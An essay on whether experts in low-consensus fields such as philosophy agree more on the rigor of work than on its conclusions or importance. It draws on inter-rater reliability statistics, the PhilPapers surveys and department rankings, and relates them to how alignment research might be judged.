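# Agreement on Rigor versus Agreement on Importance in Fields with Little Consensus

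## Four things experts can agree about, and how agreement is measured

A low-consensus field is one whose experts remain divided on the answers to its central questions. Philosophy is the standard example. Philosophers have argued for centuries about free will, consciousness and the basis of morality without settling any of them. They still referee one another's papers and hire one another, and many say they know good work when they see it, even when they reject its conclusion. People often assume that experts who cannot agree on the answers, or on which questions matter most, can at least agree on whether a piece of work is rigorous. Researchers can check that assumption by measuring agreement. The result matters for AI safety, another low-consensus field, where people now have to decide which research to rely on.

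The free will debate shows what this kind of agreement looks like. Peter van Inwagen, an incompatibilist, holds that if the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, nobody can ever act otherwise than they do. His main argument, the Consequence Argument, is that nobody can change the past or the laws, so if those together fix all our acts, we cannot change our acts either. David Lewis, a compatibilist, replied in "Are We Free to Break the Laws?". Suppose I keep my hand down in a world where the laws fix everything. Lewis granted that if I had raised it, some law would have been broken, but he argued that this would have happened slightly earlier and that raising my hand would not have caused it. He concluded that I need only the ability to do something such that, if I did it, a law would have been broken, which is much less alarming than the ability to break a law. Van Inwagen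 answered that Lewis was still crediting ordinary people with the ability to perform miracles.

Van Inwagen also called Lewis's paper "the finest essay that has ever been written in defense of compatibilism". Graham (2017) quotes the remark in *Thinking about Free Will*, a review of van Inwagen's collected essays. Graham considers Lewis's reply decisive and van Inwagen's answer to it a failure, but he calls van Inwagen's earlier book the best modern treatment of the subject. People are sometimes more generous in print than in referee reports. Still, it is hard to imagine either philosopher rejecting the work he praised if he had refereed it.

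Van Inwagen and Graham disagree about correctness, which is whether a work's conclusion is true. Their praise concerns rigor, importance and competence, which the phrase "good work" does not distinguish. Rigor is whether the stated premises, methods and evidence properly support the conclusion, whatever one thinks of the premises. Importance is how much would follow for the field or for some practical goal if the work were right. Competence is the researcher's skill as shown in the work, whether or not anyone accepts the conclusions.

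Some review forms already separate these qualities. Reviewers of grant proposals at the American Institute of Biological Sciences give separate scores for approach, significance and investigators, which correspond roughly to rigor, importance and competence, as Erosheva, Martinková and Lee describe in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*. They don't score correctness, since a proposal has no result yet. For journal articles, Thelwall and Hołyst (2023), in *Can journal reviewers dependably assess rigour, significance, and originality in theoretical papers?*, treat the three qualities in their title as the core of research quality across disciplines. Originality is a further quality because a paper can be highly original and still be wrong, careless or pointless.

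### How the four come apart

Rigorous work can reach a false conclusion because evidence can be misleading. A detective who reasons faultlessly from planted fingerprints will accuse the wrong person. Lewis (1989) pointed out in *Academic Appointments*, an essay on university hiring, that anyone who reaches the right conclusion from misleading evidence must have weighed it badly.

Theoretical computer science provided a large example in October 2026. Since 1999 researchers had relied on the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), a conjecture about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula with *n* variables can be made true. ETH states that for some constant *c* greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time at least $2^{cn}$. Researchers used it to show that many other problems are hard if ETH is true. For example, if ETH is true, no method for finding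 *k* mutually connected points in a network is much faster than trying every combination.

Then an OpenAI model found an algorithm whose running time is roughly 2 to the power of $n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$, up to a constant in the exponent. That exponent divided by *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the exponent eventually falls below *cn* for every positive *c*, and ETH is false. Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, adds that the failure of ETH does not make its implications false. The network problem may be as hard as everyone thought. The refutation did not reveal a mistake in the old proofs either, and a referee who judged them rigorous in September 2026 was right to do so. It only removed the support they gave to the claim that the other problems are hard.

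The same episode shows why experts judging a result's importance need to specify the purpose. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated the input size at which the new algorithm first does anything cleverer than trying every possibility. For the version with the best bound, that size is $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store such an input. The result matters to complexity theory because it removes the premise of every lower bound that depended on ETH, but it doesn't help anyone who has a timetable to solve.

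Work can also be true but trivial. An exact count of the commas in Hume's *Treatise* would be correct, and rigorous if the counter was careful, but almost nothing would follow from it. According to Lewis, mathematicians agree confidently about what is true and how to tell, and disagree only about what is fruitful and interesting. If he is right, experts in a field can agree almost completely about correctness and still be divided on importance.

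The P versus NP problem regularly attracts work that is important but careless. It asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check, and few results in mathematics would matter more than an answer. In 2025 the journal *Frontiers of Computer Science* published a paper that claimed to prove that the answer is no. Allender and Williams (2025), in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, objected that its argument "falls far short of a proof" because it makes an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms for the SAT problem. The blog *Computational Complexity* (2025) printed the critics' protest, which also urged the publisher to find out how the paper had passed peer review, and linked to the authors' reply. The answer to P versus NP may well be no, in which case the paper's conclusion is true and of the greatest importance, but the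 paper still does not establish it.

Unlike the other three, competence belongs to a person, so a single paper is only a sample of it. A capable researcher can publish a weak paper for reasons such as a deadline or a department that counts publications. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, complains that his own field has drifted towards papers that are just good enough for a conference to accept. He is more worried about the reverse case, a strong paper that reveals little about its author. Theorists list authors alphabetically, which already hid who had done what, and AI now makes it easier to prove theorems and write them up. To judge competence by something other than the paper, Fortnow recommends hiring guidelines proposed by a group of theory faculty, which call for looking at no more than three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and probing how thoroughly the candidate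 understands them.

### Two meanings of "soundness"

The word "sound" can cause confusion here because it has two established uses. In logic, an argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. A sound argument therefore has a true conclusion, so nobody can consistently call an argument sound and reject its conclusion. On review forms, "sound" means something close to "rigorous". Reviewers for one interdisciplinary conference that Thelwall and Hołyst discuss scored soundness alongside relevance, novelty and significance. A reviewer can give a paper a high score for this kind of soundness even if she believes the paper is mistaken.

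The argument "ETH is true; if ETH is true, the network problem is hard; therefore the network problem is hard" is valid but unsound in the logician's sense, because ETH is false. Yet any competent reviewer in 2025 would have given a paper built on it full marks for soundness. Philosophers tend to use the logical sense, and use it carefully. In *Van Inwagen on Free Will*, Fischer objects that van Inwagen's argument relies on a highly controversial premise, and that van Inwagen's evidence for it supports weaker premises just as well, ones that a compatibilist can accept. But he writes that he does not plan to show that the argument is "obviously unsound".

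### Why alignment research needs a standard

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as intended and to find out whether they do. Some of it is experimental and some is conceptual, meaning that experiments and formal proofs can do little to check it. AI systems are beginning to do parts of this work, as they do in other research, because they can write code, run experiments and draft papers quickly and in bulk. Alignment research also has its own reason to use them. If AI systems improve faster than human researchers can study them, automated research may be the only kind that keeps pace.

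The difficulty then moves from producing results to judging them. Schaffner and Torgler (2026), in *AI shifts scientific excellence from output to judgement*, argue that this is happening across science, as output becomes abundant while judgment that someone takes responsibility for stays scarce. It has already happened in mathematics, where OpenAI released 372 results at once on October 6, 2026. Some came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, hardly any human had yet understood any of the results. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years towards one of the theorems, and she could not read the paper without help from an AI.

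Mathematicians can use Lean to establish that a theorem is correct before anybody has understood the proof. Most alignment research has no equivalent. For example, a proposed method for detecting deception in a model may come with a plausible argument and some encouraging experiments, and a developer has to decide whether that is enough to justify releasing the model. An acceptance standard is the rule by which people judge whether research is good enough to fund, build on or rely on. Where no machine can check the work, the standard has to draw on expert judgment of correctness, rigor, importance or competence, and it will be a poor standard if experts cannot agree on the quality they are asked to judge.

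### Putting a number on agreement

The obvious measure of agreement is the share of cases in which two judges give the same verdict. But this share can be high by chance when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose two referees each accept 20% of papers, choosing at random and independently. They will both accept a paper 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) and both reject it 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so they will agree 68% of the time.

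Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that the judges could have achieved beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_a - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_a$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected from chance. If the two referees in fact agree on 76% of papers, kappa is (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.25. A value of 1 would be perfect agreement, and 0 no better than dice. For 100 papers, the verdicts behind that figure look like this:

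| | Referee B accepts | Referee B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Referee A accepts | 8 | 12 |
| Referee A rejects | 12 | 68 |

Referee B would reject 12 of the 20 papers that referee A would publish. Most of the 76% agreement comes from papers that both would reject. If each referee had accepted half of all papers, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 76% would have given a kappa of 0.52.

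Krippendorff's alpha is another statistic of the same form. It can be calculated when some scores are missing, and it can count a small difference on a numerical scale as less of a disagreement than a large one. Reinstein (2025), in *Unjournal data update*, uses it for the scores of The Unjournal, which commissions evaluations of research papers. Reinstein also points out that two evaluators may agree because they share a prejudice, so scores can be reliable (the evaluators match) without being valid (the scores measure what they are meant to measure).

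For numerical scores the usual measure is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the papers and not between the judges. Thelwall and Hołyst recommend the version for cases where different reviewers score different papers, which is how journals work. With *k* judges per paper the formula is:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{MS_{\text{between}} - MS_{\text{within}}}{MS_{\text{between}} + (k-1)\,MS_{\text{within}}}$$

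The mean square between papers measures how widely the papers' average scores spread around the overall average. The mean square within papers measures how far judges' scores for the same paper differ from that paper's average. With two judges, the mean square within papers is half the average squared gap between their scores. If the mean squares are 1.4 between papers and 0.6 within, the ICC is (1.4 − 0.6) / (1.4 + 0.6), which is 0.40. This means 40% of the variance in a single judge's scores reflects the papers, and the other 60% reflects who happened to be judging. This version of the ICC is also lower when judges differ in severity. If one judge always scores a point below the other, the ICC is less than 1 even though their ordinary correlation is perfect.

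Readers should check whether an ICC describes one judge or the average of several, because averaging cancels some of the noise and so raises the ICC. An ICC of 0.40 for one judge becomes 0.57 for the average of two and 0.67 for the average of three. In *When zero may not be zero* (2021), Erosheva, Martinková and Lee report both kinds for two sets of American grant reviews. One reviewer's score had a reliability of 0.37 at the American Institute of Biological Sciences and 0.34 at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), while the average of three reviewers reached 0.64 and 0.61. By a common rule of thumb, which rates anything below 0.4 as poor and anything from 0.6 to 0.74 as good, reliability in both sets was poor for one reviewer but good for the average of three.

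In a simpler design, judges see two items and say which is better. Two judges who guess will agree on 50% of pairs, so 50% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0, and 60% to a kappa of only 0.2. Agreement rates look low in this design even when the judges are fairly good. If two judges each independently pick the better item 75% of the time, they will agree on 62.5% of pairs (56.25% where both are right and 6.25% where both are wrong).

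### Why agreement falls when the weakest work is gone

All of these measures depend on which items the judges see. In the ICC example, the variance splits into 0.4 from the papers and 0.6 from the judges. If an editor rejects the weakest submissions before review and the variance among the remaining papers drops to 0.1, the ICC falls from 0.40 to 0.1 / 0.7, or about 0.14, even though the judges are just as careful as before. Statisticians call this range restriction. It also affects pairwise choices, because items of similar quality are harder to tell apart.

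Overlooking the range of quality in a sample can lead to large mistakes. In 2018 Pier and colleagues reported no agreement among reviewers of 25 grant proposals, and later writers cited the finding as evidence that peer review is completely arbitrary. But the NIH had already funded all 25. Erosheva and colleagues examined two datasets that covered the full range of applications, one with 72 and the other with 2,076. When they removed roughly the worst-scoring quarter and recalculated reliability, the estimate for a single reviewer fell to zero or nearly zero in both. This is partly because the standard methods can return exactly zero when each proposal has only two or three reviewers, even if some real agreement exists.

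Their demonstration probably overstates the effect of an ordinary filter. They selected the best proposals using the same scores whose reliability they were measuring, which necessarily narrows the range of average scores, whereas an editor or an earlier panel would filter on separate judgments. The demonstration does show that agreement can be zero among excellent proposals and still be decent across all proposals.

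Filtering is also one reason figures from different studies are hard to compare. Thelwall and Hołyst collected ICCs for reviewers' overall recommendations, ranging from 0.17 at one journal to 0.71 in a small study of health science reviews, and they warn that such values are never fully comparable. Reviewers may read the scale differently, or an editor may have chosen them because their expertise differs. It is safer to compare scores for rigor and importance that the same reviewers gave to the same papers. Even then, a filter can act on one quality more than the other. If editors screen out careless papers but let unimportant ones through, the remaining papers will vary less in rigor than in importance, and agreement on rigor will look worse than it would across all submissions.

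## Agreement on conclusions: what the PhilPapers surveys found

David Bourget and David Chalmers, who run PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research, conducted the two largest surveys of how far philosophers agree about which views are correct. They asked professional philosophers for their answers to well-known questions, such as whether there is a god and whether we have free will.

For *What do philosophers believe?*, Bourget and Chalmers (2014) invited all 1,972 regular faculty members of 99 leading philosophy departments to take a survey in November 2009, and 931 (47.2%) completed it. Each of the 30 questions came with two to four short labels, such as "theism or atheism". Respondents could accept a label, lean toward it, or choose another response, for example that both answers are right, that the question is too unclear, or that they did not know the issue well enough. Bourget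 and Chalmers chose departments strong in analytic philosophy, the dominant tradition in English-speaking countries, so the results are weak evidence about other traditions.

The second survey, in October and November 2020, went to 7,685 philosophers who either worked in English-speaking countries or published in English. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report that 1,785 of them (23%) completed it. The survey now had 100 questions. Everyone had to answer 40 main questions and ten drawn at random from the other 60, and 925 people answered all 100. The new form also made it easier to endorse more than one answer. Because most of the philosophers invited did not complete the survey, those who did may well differ from those who didn't. Bourget and Chalmers reweighted the results by gender and specialism, which moved few of them by more than three percentage points,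 but they could not correct for traits they had no data on.

### From near-consensus to an even split

These are the 2020 results for eight of the main questions, ordered by the share of respondents who accepted or leaned toward the most popular answer:

| Question | Most popular answer | Rival answers | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| External world | Non-skeptical realism 79.5% | Idealism 6.6%, skepticism 5.4% | 9.8% |
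| A priori knowledge | Yes 72.8% | No 18.5% | 8.7% |
| God | Atheism 66.9% | Theism 18.9% | 14.0% |
| Free will | Compatibilism 59.2% | Libertarianism 18.8%, no free will 11.2% | 11.4% |
| Mind | Physicalism 51.9% | Non-physicalism 32.1% | 15.9% |
| Abstract objects | Nominalism 41.9% | Platonism 38.4% | 19.7% |
| Newcomb's problem | Two boxes 39.0% | One box 31.2% | 30.2% |
| Normative ethics | Virtue ethics 37.0% | Deontology 32.1%, consequentialism 30.6% | 18.2% |

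Non-skeptical realists think that a world exists outside our minds and that we can know about it. A priori knowledge does not rest on experience. Libertarians about free will agree with van Inwagen that free will is incompatible with determinism, and add that we have free will. Platonists believe that abstract objects such as numbers exist, and nominalists deny it. The three positions in normative ethics differ over whether morality is fundamentally about good character, duties or consequences. The figures for that question add up to more than 100% because many people endorsed more than one position.

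Newcomb's problem is a puzzle about rational choice. You can take a closed box, or take both it and an open box containing a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. Two-boxers argue that the million is already there or not, so taking both boxes gets you an extra thousand either way. One-boxers point out that people who take only the closed box nearly always get the million.

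These percentages imply that two respondents picked at random have about a 64% chance of favouring the same listed view on the external world, 40% on free will and 25% on Newcomb's problem. On normative ethics the chance is only about 15%, counting only people who endorsed a single view.

Many of these opinions are also tentative. Of the 25.9% of respondents who favoured deontology in 2009, most only leaned toward it (16.0% of all respondents, against 9.9% who accepted it). By contrast, 61.4% accepted non-skeptical realism outright. A low figure for the leading view does not always mean disagreement, because it may count people who gave no opinion. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 714 of the 1,785 respondents in 2020 skipped Newcomb's problem or did not know it well enough, and the 2020 percentages above exclude them. The 2009 figures included such people under "other", and two-boxing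 got 31.4%. The higher figure of 39.0% in 2020 is due to this change of denominator and does not show that two-boxing became more popular.

### Little movement in eleven years

To compare the two years, Bourget and Chalmers used 100 departments similar to the original 99, from which 648 of 2,407 philosophers responded in 2020. They counted only people who endorsed a single answer and put everyone else under "other". Compatibilism rose from 59.1% to 62.8%, atheism from 72.8% to 74.2%, and non-skeptical realism from 81.6% to 83.2%. Two-boxing went from 31.4% to 31.2%. Classical logic, the standard system taught in introductory courses, fell the most, from 51.6% to 39.8%. Invariantism, the view that the standard for truly saying someone "knows" something is the same in every context, fell from 31.1% to 21.0%.

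These figures show no sign of a general move towards consensus. On 29 repeated questions, the most popular answer gained share on 11 and lost share on 18. Part of the loss probably comes from the new form, which let people endorse two answers, because those who did were counted as "other". Among people who chose a single listed answer, the gains and losses are about even.

Bourget and Chalmers also compared the answers of people who responded in both years. Most views gained or lost less than two points, which they take to support the common impression that philosophers rarely change their minds. But these are net figures, so if fifty people became compatibilists and fifty others gave up compatibilism, the total would not change.

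Some answers depended on the order of the questions. One question asked whether to divert a runaway trolley from a track with five people on it to a track with one. Another asked whether to push a man off a footbridge to save five. Among those who gave a definite answer, 89% or 78% favored diverting the trolley, depending on which question they saw first. Such effects seem to be rare. Bourget and Chalmers tested every pair of questions and found only one other order effect that was hard to attribute to chance.

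### Do specialists agree more?

One might expect people who have spent years on a question to agree about it more than their colleagues do. Sometimes they do, but sometimes they agree less. This table gives some of the largest gaps from 2020, with "other" answers removed:

| View | Specialists | Other philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Race is social | 96% | 72% |
| Aesthetic value is objective | 75% | 53% |
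| Take one box in Newcomb's problem | 23% | 46% |
| Classical logic | 54% | 73% |
| Contextualism about knowledge claims | 50% | 71% |
| Theism | 78% | 17% |

Decision theorists are much more united on Newcomb's problem than other philosophers, and most of them would take both boxes. But logicians are more divided than other philosophers about classical logic, and epistemologists are evenly split between contextualism and invariantism, while other philosophers mostly accept contextualism. Philosophers of religion agree with one another about God's existence roughly as much as other philosophers do, but most of them are theists and most other philosophers are atheists. Many philosophers of religion may have entered the field because they already believed in God. Bourget and Chalmers point out that their data cannot separate the effect of philosophers' opinions on their choice of specialism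 from the effect of specialism on their opinions.

Specialists also reject the listed answers more often, for example by saying that the question is unclear or that an intermediate view is right. In 2009 they did so 15.4% of the time, against 12.2% for non-specialists. On empiricism versus rationalism, the figure for specialists was 38.8%. Bourget and Chalmers suggest that such debates need finer distinctions. If so, the labels may hide some agreement among specialists. They can also hide disagreement, since two self-described compatibilists may have quite different accounts of freedom.

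### Philosophers misjudge their colleagues' views

In 2009 Bourget and Chalmers also ran the Metasurvey, in which they asked people to predict the results of the main survey. For each question, respondents estimated what percentage of the philosophers at the 99 departments would favour each answer. PhilPapers counts 727 participants, 216 of them from those departments.

The predictions of these 216 were off by 14.8 percentage points on average, after removal of the "other" answers. On a question with two answers, that is roughly the difference between an even split and a 65–35 majority. As a group they picked the wrong leading view on four questions, among them normative ethics, where they expected consequentialism to beat deontology. The most common mistake was to underestimate consensus:

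| View | Average prediction | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific realism | 67.0% | 86.6% |
| Divert the trolley | 70.5% | 89.9% |
| There is an analytic-synthetic distinction | 50.0% | 70.6% |
| Aesthetic value is subjective | 67.7% | 45.7% |

(The analytic-synthetic distinction separates sentences that are true by meaning alone, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", from sentences whose truth also depends on the world.) Aesthetic value was an exception. The philosophers expected a clear majority for subjectivism, but the actual split was close to even, with objectivism slightly ahead. On average, they slightly underestimated support for their own views, so they weren't simply projecting their opinions onto others.

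These errors can affect how philosophers write and judge papers. Bourget and Chalmers describe an author who accepts the analytic-synthetic distinction and thinks it would strengthen her article, but leaves it out because she believes most philosophers reject it. Most in fact accept it, so she has made her article worse by her own standards for no reason. A referee with the same false belief might demand a defence of a premise that most readers would grant. The Metasurvey is also a reason to be cautious about the claim that philosophers know good work when they see it. A philosopher who says her colleagues share her standards is again estimating what they think, and that estimate also needs checking.

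### Chalmers on convergence

Chalmers (2014), in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, uses the 2009 results to argue that philosophers have not converged on the truth about the big questions nearly as much as scientists have. He defines a field's big questions at a given time as those its members would list as such at that time. He measures convergence over a period by the increase in agreement on whichever answer is dominant at the end, and counts it as large if it matches the convergence in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology over the same period.

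The argument has two premises:

1. There has not been large convergence on the big questions of philosophy.
2. If there has not been large convergence on them, there has not been large convergence to the truth about them.

The second premise could be false, because "large" means large by comparison with the sciences. If scientists had mostly converged on falsehoods, philosophers could have converged less than scientists overall and still have converged more on the truth. Chalmers thinks this is unlikely, so the argument depends mostly on the first premise.

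As evidence that philosophers have not converged much on the big questions, Chalmers observes that only one answer in the 2009 survey had more than 80% support, and that on 23 of the 30 questions no answer reached 60%. But one survey cannot show whether views have converged over time. Chalmers says that a proper test would need surveys from 1809 and 1909, and equivalent ones in the sciences. As a partial substitute, he compares two lists. David Hilbert set out 23 problems for mathematics in 1900, and by Chalmers's count in 2014 mathematicians had clearly solved about ten and partly solved seven. Philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of the questions Bertrand Russell discussed in *The Problems of Philosophy* in 1912.

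The comparison is suggestive, but it involves only two lists, and they had different purposes. Hilbert set tasks for working mathematicians, while Russell introduced general readers to puzzles that had already gone unsolved for centuries.

Chalmers argues that philosophers haven't converged because their arguments nearly always have a premise that opponents can deny without giving up much. Mathematicians start from axioms, and scientists from observations, that hardly anyone in their field will reject. Philosophers can use those too, but reaching a conclusion about, say, the mind takes a further premise, which opponents deny. He calls the result "sophisticated disagreement". In his reply to the Consequence Argument, for example, Lewis remained a compatibilist by accepting a surprising claim about what people can do in a world governed by fixed laws.

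Chalmers accepts that philosophy has made progress other than convergence, since philosophers understand the issues better than they used to and have found new positions and better arguments. He also thinks that an individual may know the answer to a big question even though her peers reject it. But he denies that philosophers collectively know the answers, because a community does not know something if its experts seriously disagree about it.

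Most philosophers seem to share his moderate view of progress. In 2020, 41.7% of respondents said there is a lot of philosophical progress, 46.6% said a little and only 3.8% said none. More of them, 56.2%, said there is a lot of philosophical knowledge, while 32.5% said a little and 3.6% said none. Metaphilosophers, who study philosophy itself, were more pessimistic, and 12% of those who chose a listed answer said there is no philosophical knowledge. When asked about the most important aim of philosophy, more people chose understanding (55.8%) than truth or knowledge (42.2%), although they could choose several answers. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) describes some philosophers who go further and respond to the worry about consensus by retreating to the position that philosophical questions have no true or false answers, or that knowing the answers is not a primary goal.

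In the 2020 survey, 70.2% of respondents said that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree. Someone who believes this can think an opponent is mistaken without finding fault in her reasoning.

### Contested questions and smaller claims

The surveys may understate agreement in philosophy because Bourget and Chalmers picked questions that philosophers argue about. In 2009 they looked for widely discussed topics, which tends to exclude settled questions, and tested drafts on about 50 philosophers. In 2020 they wanted questions that suited a multiple-choice format and were familiar to at least half of the people invited. A nearly settled question in the 2020 survey did produce near consensus. When asked which groups have some conscious members, 95.1% of respondents included adult humans, and only two people rejected that answer.

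This is the range restriction described earlier, applied to questions instead of papers. Physicists would also look deeply divided if a survey asked them only about the interpretation of quantum mechanics.

Chalmers anticipates this objection. He accepts that disagreement is part of what makes a question big, so he proposes measuring convergence on the questions that were big at the start of a period, many of which could have been settled by the end. He also considers that settled questions may leave philosophy, as many did when psychology, logic, linguistics and economics became separate fields, but he thinks there are too few of them to bring philosophy level with the sciences. The objection therefore works against treating the survey percentages as the amount of agreement in philosophy as a whole. It is much weaker against Chalmers's claim, which is only about the big questions.

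Another reply is that philosophers agree about smaller things: that a certain theory fails, that two ideas are distinct, or that one view commits you to another. Van Inwagen, whom Chalmers quotes, says that any thesis that all or most philosophers affirm is negative. Both give the example of the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. Suppose a woman looks at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago and so reads the right time from it. Her belief is true and she has good reason for it, but she doesn't seem to know what time it is. Edmund Gettier published counterexamples like this in 1963, and philosophers often cite them as a refutation that everybody accepts.

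The 2020 results suggest that not all philosophers reject the analysis of knowledge as justified true belief. 23.6% of respondents accepted or leaned toward it, 32.2% preferred some other analysis, and 30.6% thought that no analysis is right. Epistemologists were less likely than others to choose justified true belief, but 20% of the epistemologists who picked a listed answer still did. Some respondents may have been thinking of justified true belief plus an extra condition, although they could have chosen "other analysis" for that. Most philosophers do reject the old theory, so the reply is partly right, but the dissent is larger than one would expect for a standard example of consensus. Distinctions can be controversial too. A quarter of respondents denied that there is an analytic-synthetic distinction.

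The evidence on conditional claims is indirect. Philosophers who think you would survive teletransportation, in which a machine rebuilds you from new matter, also tend to think you would survive the replacement of your brain by a digital emulation (the correlation was 0.65). Wide agreement that the two views are either both right or both wrong would explain this correlation. But people with similar temperaments might also accept both views without seeing a logical connection, and Bourget and Chalmers did not ask about the connection. Van Inwagen and Lewis provide a clearer case. They disagree about free will, but they agree that a compatibilist who accepts the fixity of the past must explain how the ability to act otherwise is compatible with the laws of nature.

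### What the surveys did not ask

The surveys asked philosophers for their views. Nobody had to rate a paper, an argument's validity or a colleague's skill, so the surveys did not measure whether philosophers share judgments of rigor or competence. Low agreement on conclusions is therefore compatible with high agreement on who does good work. Chalmers believes that something like this happens with arguments. He says many philosophers can agree that an argument is good if it can sway undecided people, even though committed opponents will reject one of its premises. He offers no data for this.

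A 2020 question about the strongest response to skepticism about the external world was the closest the surveys came to assessing views on the quality of arguments. Respondents split among six listed responses, none of which got more than 23%. So philosophers overwhelmingly agree that we can know about the external world but disagree on the best argument for that conclusion. People usually expect the opposite, that experts reject each other's conclusions and admire each other's arguments. However, a respondent who chose one response as the strongest could still have thought all six were rigorous.

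Bourget and Chalmers also asked which philosophical methods are the most useful or important. Most respondents endorsed conceptual analysis (70.9%), and 11.6% rejected it. But 29.0% rejected intuition-based philosophy, and more people rejected experimental philosophy (35.9%) than endorsed it (32.6%). A philosopher can dislike a method and still recognise that a colleague has applied it carefully. But if she thinks intuitions are poor evidence, she has a reason to deny that a paper built on them properly supports its conclusion. She would then disagree with the author about the paper's rigor as well as the value of its method.

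## Agreement on competence: whether philosophers recognise good work they reject

Many philosophers believe that they share standards of competence even when they disagree about conclusions. Van Inwagen's praise for Lewis fits this belief, but a few generous remarks are weak evidence. A better test is whether philosophers with opposed views, judging independently, pick out the same people or papers as good. There is a fair amount of evidence about people, nearly all of it from surveys of university departments, but very little about papers.

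### How philosophers rate departments

The best-known survey ranks graduate programmes in the English-speaking world. According to the Philosophical Gourmet Report's *Description of the Report*, the editors invited about 550 philosophers in October 2024, and 239 took part. They saw lists of the faculty in 89 departments and rated the overall quality of each faculty. Bruya's *Appearance and Reality in the Philosophical Gourmet Report* gives the scale, which runs from 5 (distinguished) to 0 (inadequate for a PhD programme). The editors asked raters to consider the quality of the philosophers' work and talent, as well as the range of areas they cover, and let each rater decide how to weight these. They deleted any score that a rater gave to their own employer or to the university that had awarded their doctorate.

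These raters disagree about much of philosophy. They include van Inwagen, a Christian and an incompatibilist, and Graham Oppy, a leading defender of atheism. If they rank departments similarly, they probably aren't just rewarding philosophers who agree with them.

In *rating and specialties* (2012), the sociologist Kieran Healy tested something close to this with data from the 2006 survey, in which 269 raters could score up to 99 departments each. He recalculated the overall ranking using only the votes of each specialism in turn, such as ethics or philosophy of mind. New York University was in the top five every time. The specialists largely agreed on the top seven or eight departments and on the bottom 20 or so, and agreed least about the middle and lower middle. The Australian National University usually made the top 20, but one group of specialists would have put it around 40th. Some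 groups had fewer than ten members, so part of this variation is noise.

Healy's *Ratings and Field Position* (2012) repeats the exercise with raters grouped by the standing of their own departments. Philosophers at low-ranked departments produced nearly the same order as those at high-ranked ones, but gave higher scores throughout. The median British rater also gave higher scores than the median American, averaging 3.35 against 2.98.

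Healy, in *Greetings, Philosophers* (2012), tested how precise the averages were by repeatedly drawing random samples from each department's ratings and recalculating its average. The departments fell into bands, such as a top three and then another three or four, and a gap of 0.1 between two departments often meant little. Brian Leiter, who founded the ranking, now uses bands too. His blog, Leiter Reports (2026), sorts departments for 2026–27 into broad peer groups, the first covering places 1 to 11.

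A ranking can be stable even if individual raters do not agree closely, because averaging over many raters removes most of their differences. If only 10% of the variance in a single rater's scores reflected differences between departments, the average scores from two separate groups of 50 raters would still correlate at about 0.85. The true share is probably much higher than 10%, since departments' averages in 2006 ranged from below 2 to above 4, but Healy does not report it. The Philosophical Gourmet Report warns students that "idiosyncrasy abounds, even at top departments", and in 2014 it began publishing the spread of votes for each department (Leiter Reports, 2014).

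The ratings by specialism come closest to judgments of individual philosophers. The Philosophical Gourmet Report's *Breakdown of Programs by Specialties* notes that they often depend on one or two people in a department. The editors report fairly high consensus on these ratings too, but it varies. In the report's *Metaphysics & Epistemology* tables, NYU's median and most common scores in philosophy of mind were both 5. Among the 25 specialists who evaluated philosophy of language, the joint programme at St Andrews and Stirling averaged 3, but the most common scores were 4 and 2, in equal numbers.

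### Reputation, importance and prestige

A rater may score a department highly because its members are skilful, or because they work on topics the rater thinks important. Thomas Hurka, a philosopher who advised the Gourmet Report, raised this problem after Healy described philosophy as a "high consensus field". In remarks reprinted in Leiter Reports' *Is "Relatively High Consensus" in Philosophy a Good Thing?* (2005), Hurka argued that agreement about departments must rest partly on agreement about which subjects matter, and he worried that this would push young philosophers towards the same few fashionable topics. One commenter replied that topics usually become fashionable for a reason. Vagueness, for instance, is a test case for the larger question of whether there is always a fact of the matter.

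If Hurka is right, the survey cannot show that philosophers agree more about competence than about importance, because each score mixes the two.

The scores may also reflect prestige. The editors leave the university's name off each list, which one rater said made it "surprisingly tough to say what I think". But most people in the field could guess the university from the philosophers' names on it. About a quarter of the 2024 raters took their doctorates at Oxford, Princeton or Harvard, so many of them may have learned whom to admire in the same places.

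Healy's data fit this worry but don't confirm it. In *Departmental and Specialty Affinities net of Reputation* (2012), Healy looked for the main patterns in departments' scores across all the specialisms. The strongest pattern was almost identical to the overall ranking, so departments that score high in one area tend to score high in the others. This could be because good departments hire well in every area, or because a department famous for its metaphysics gets some undeserved credit for its ethics.

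Daily Nous' *Prestige Bias in Philosophy* describes how prestige could stop reflecting quality. Judging work takes time, so philosophers rely on department rankings and journal reputations, and if enough of them do so, those reputations no longer depend on anyone reading the work. De Cruz, in *Prestige Bias*, argues that this distorts judgments of quality and works against women, philosophers of colour and people from poorer backgrounds. Leiter accepts part of the criticism, judging in Leiter Reports (2015) that graduates of the top programmes are stronger on average, but that a substantial minority get by mainly on prestige.

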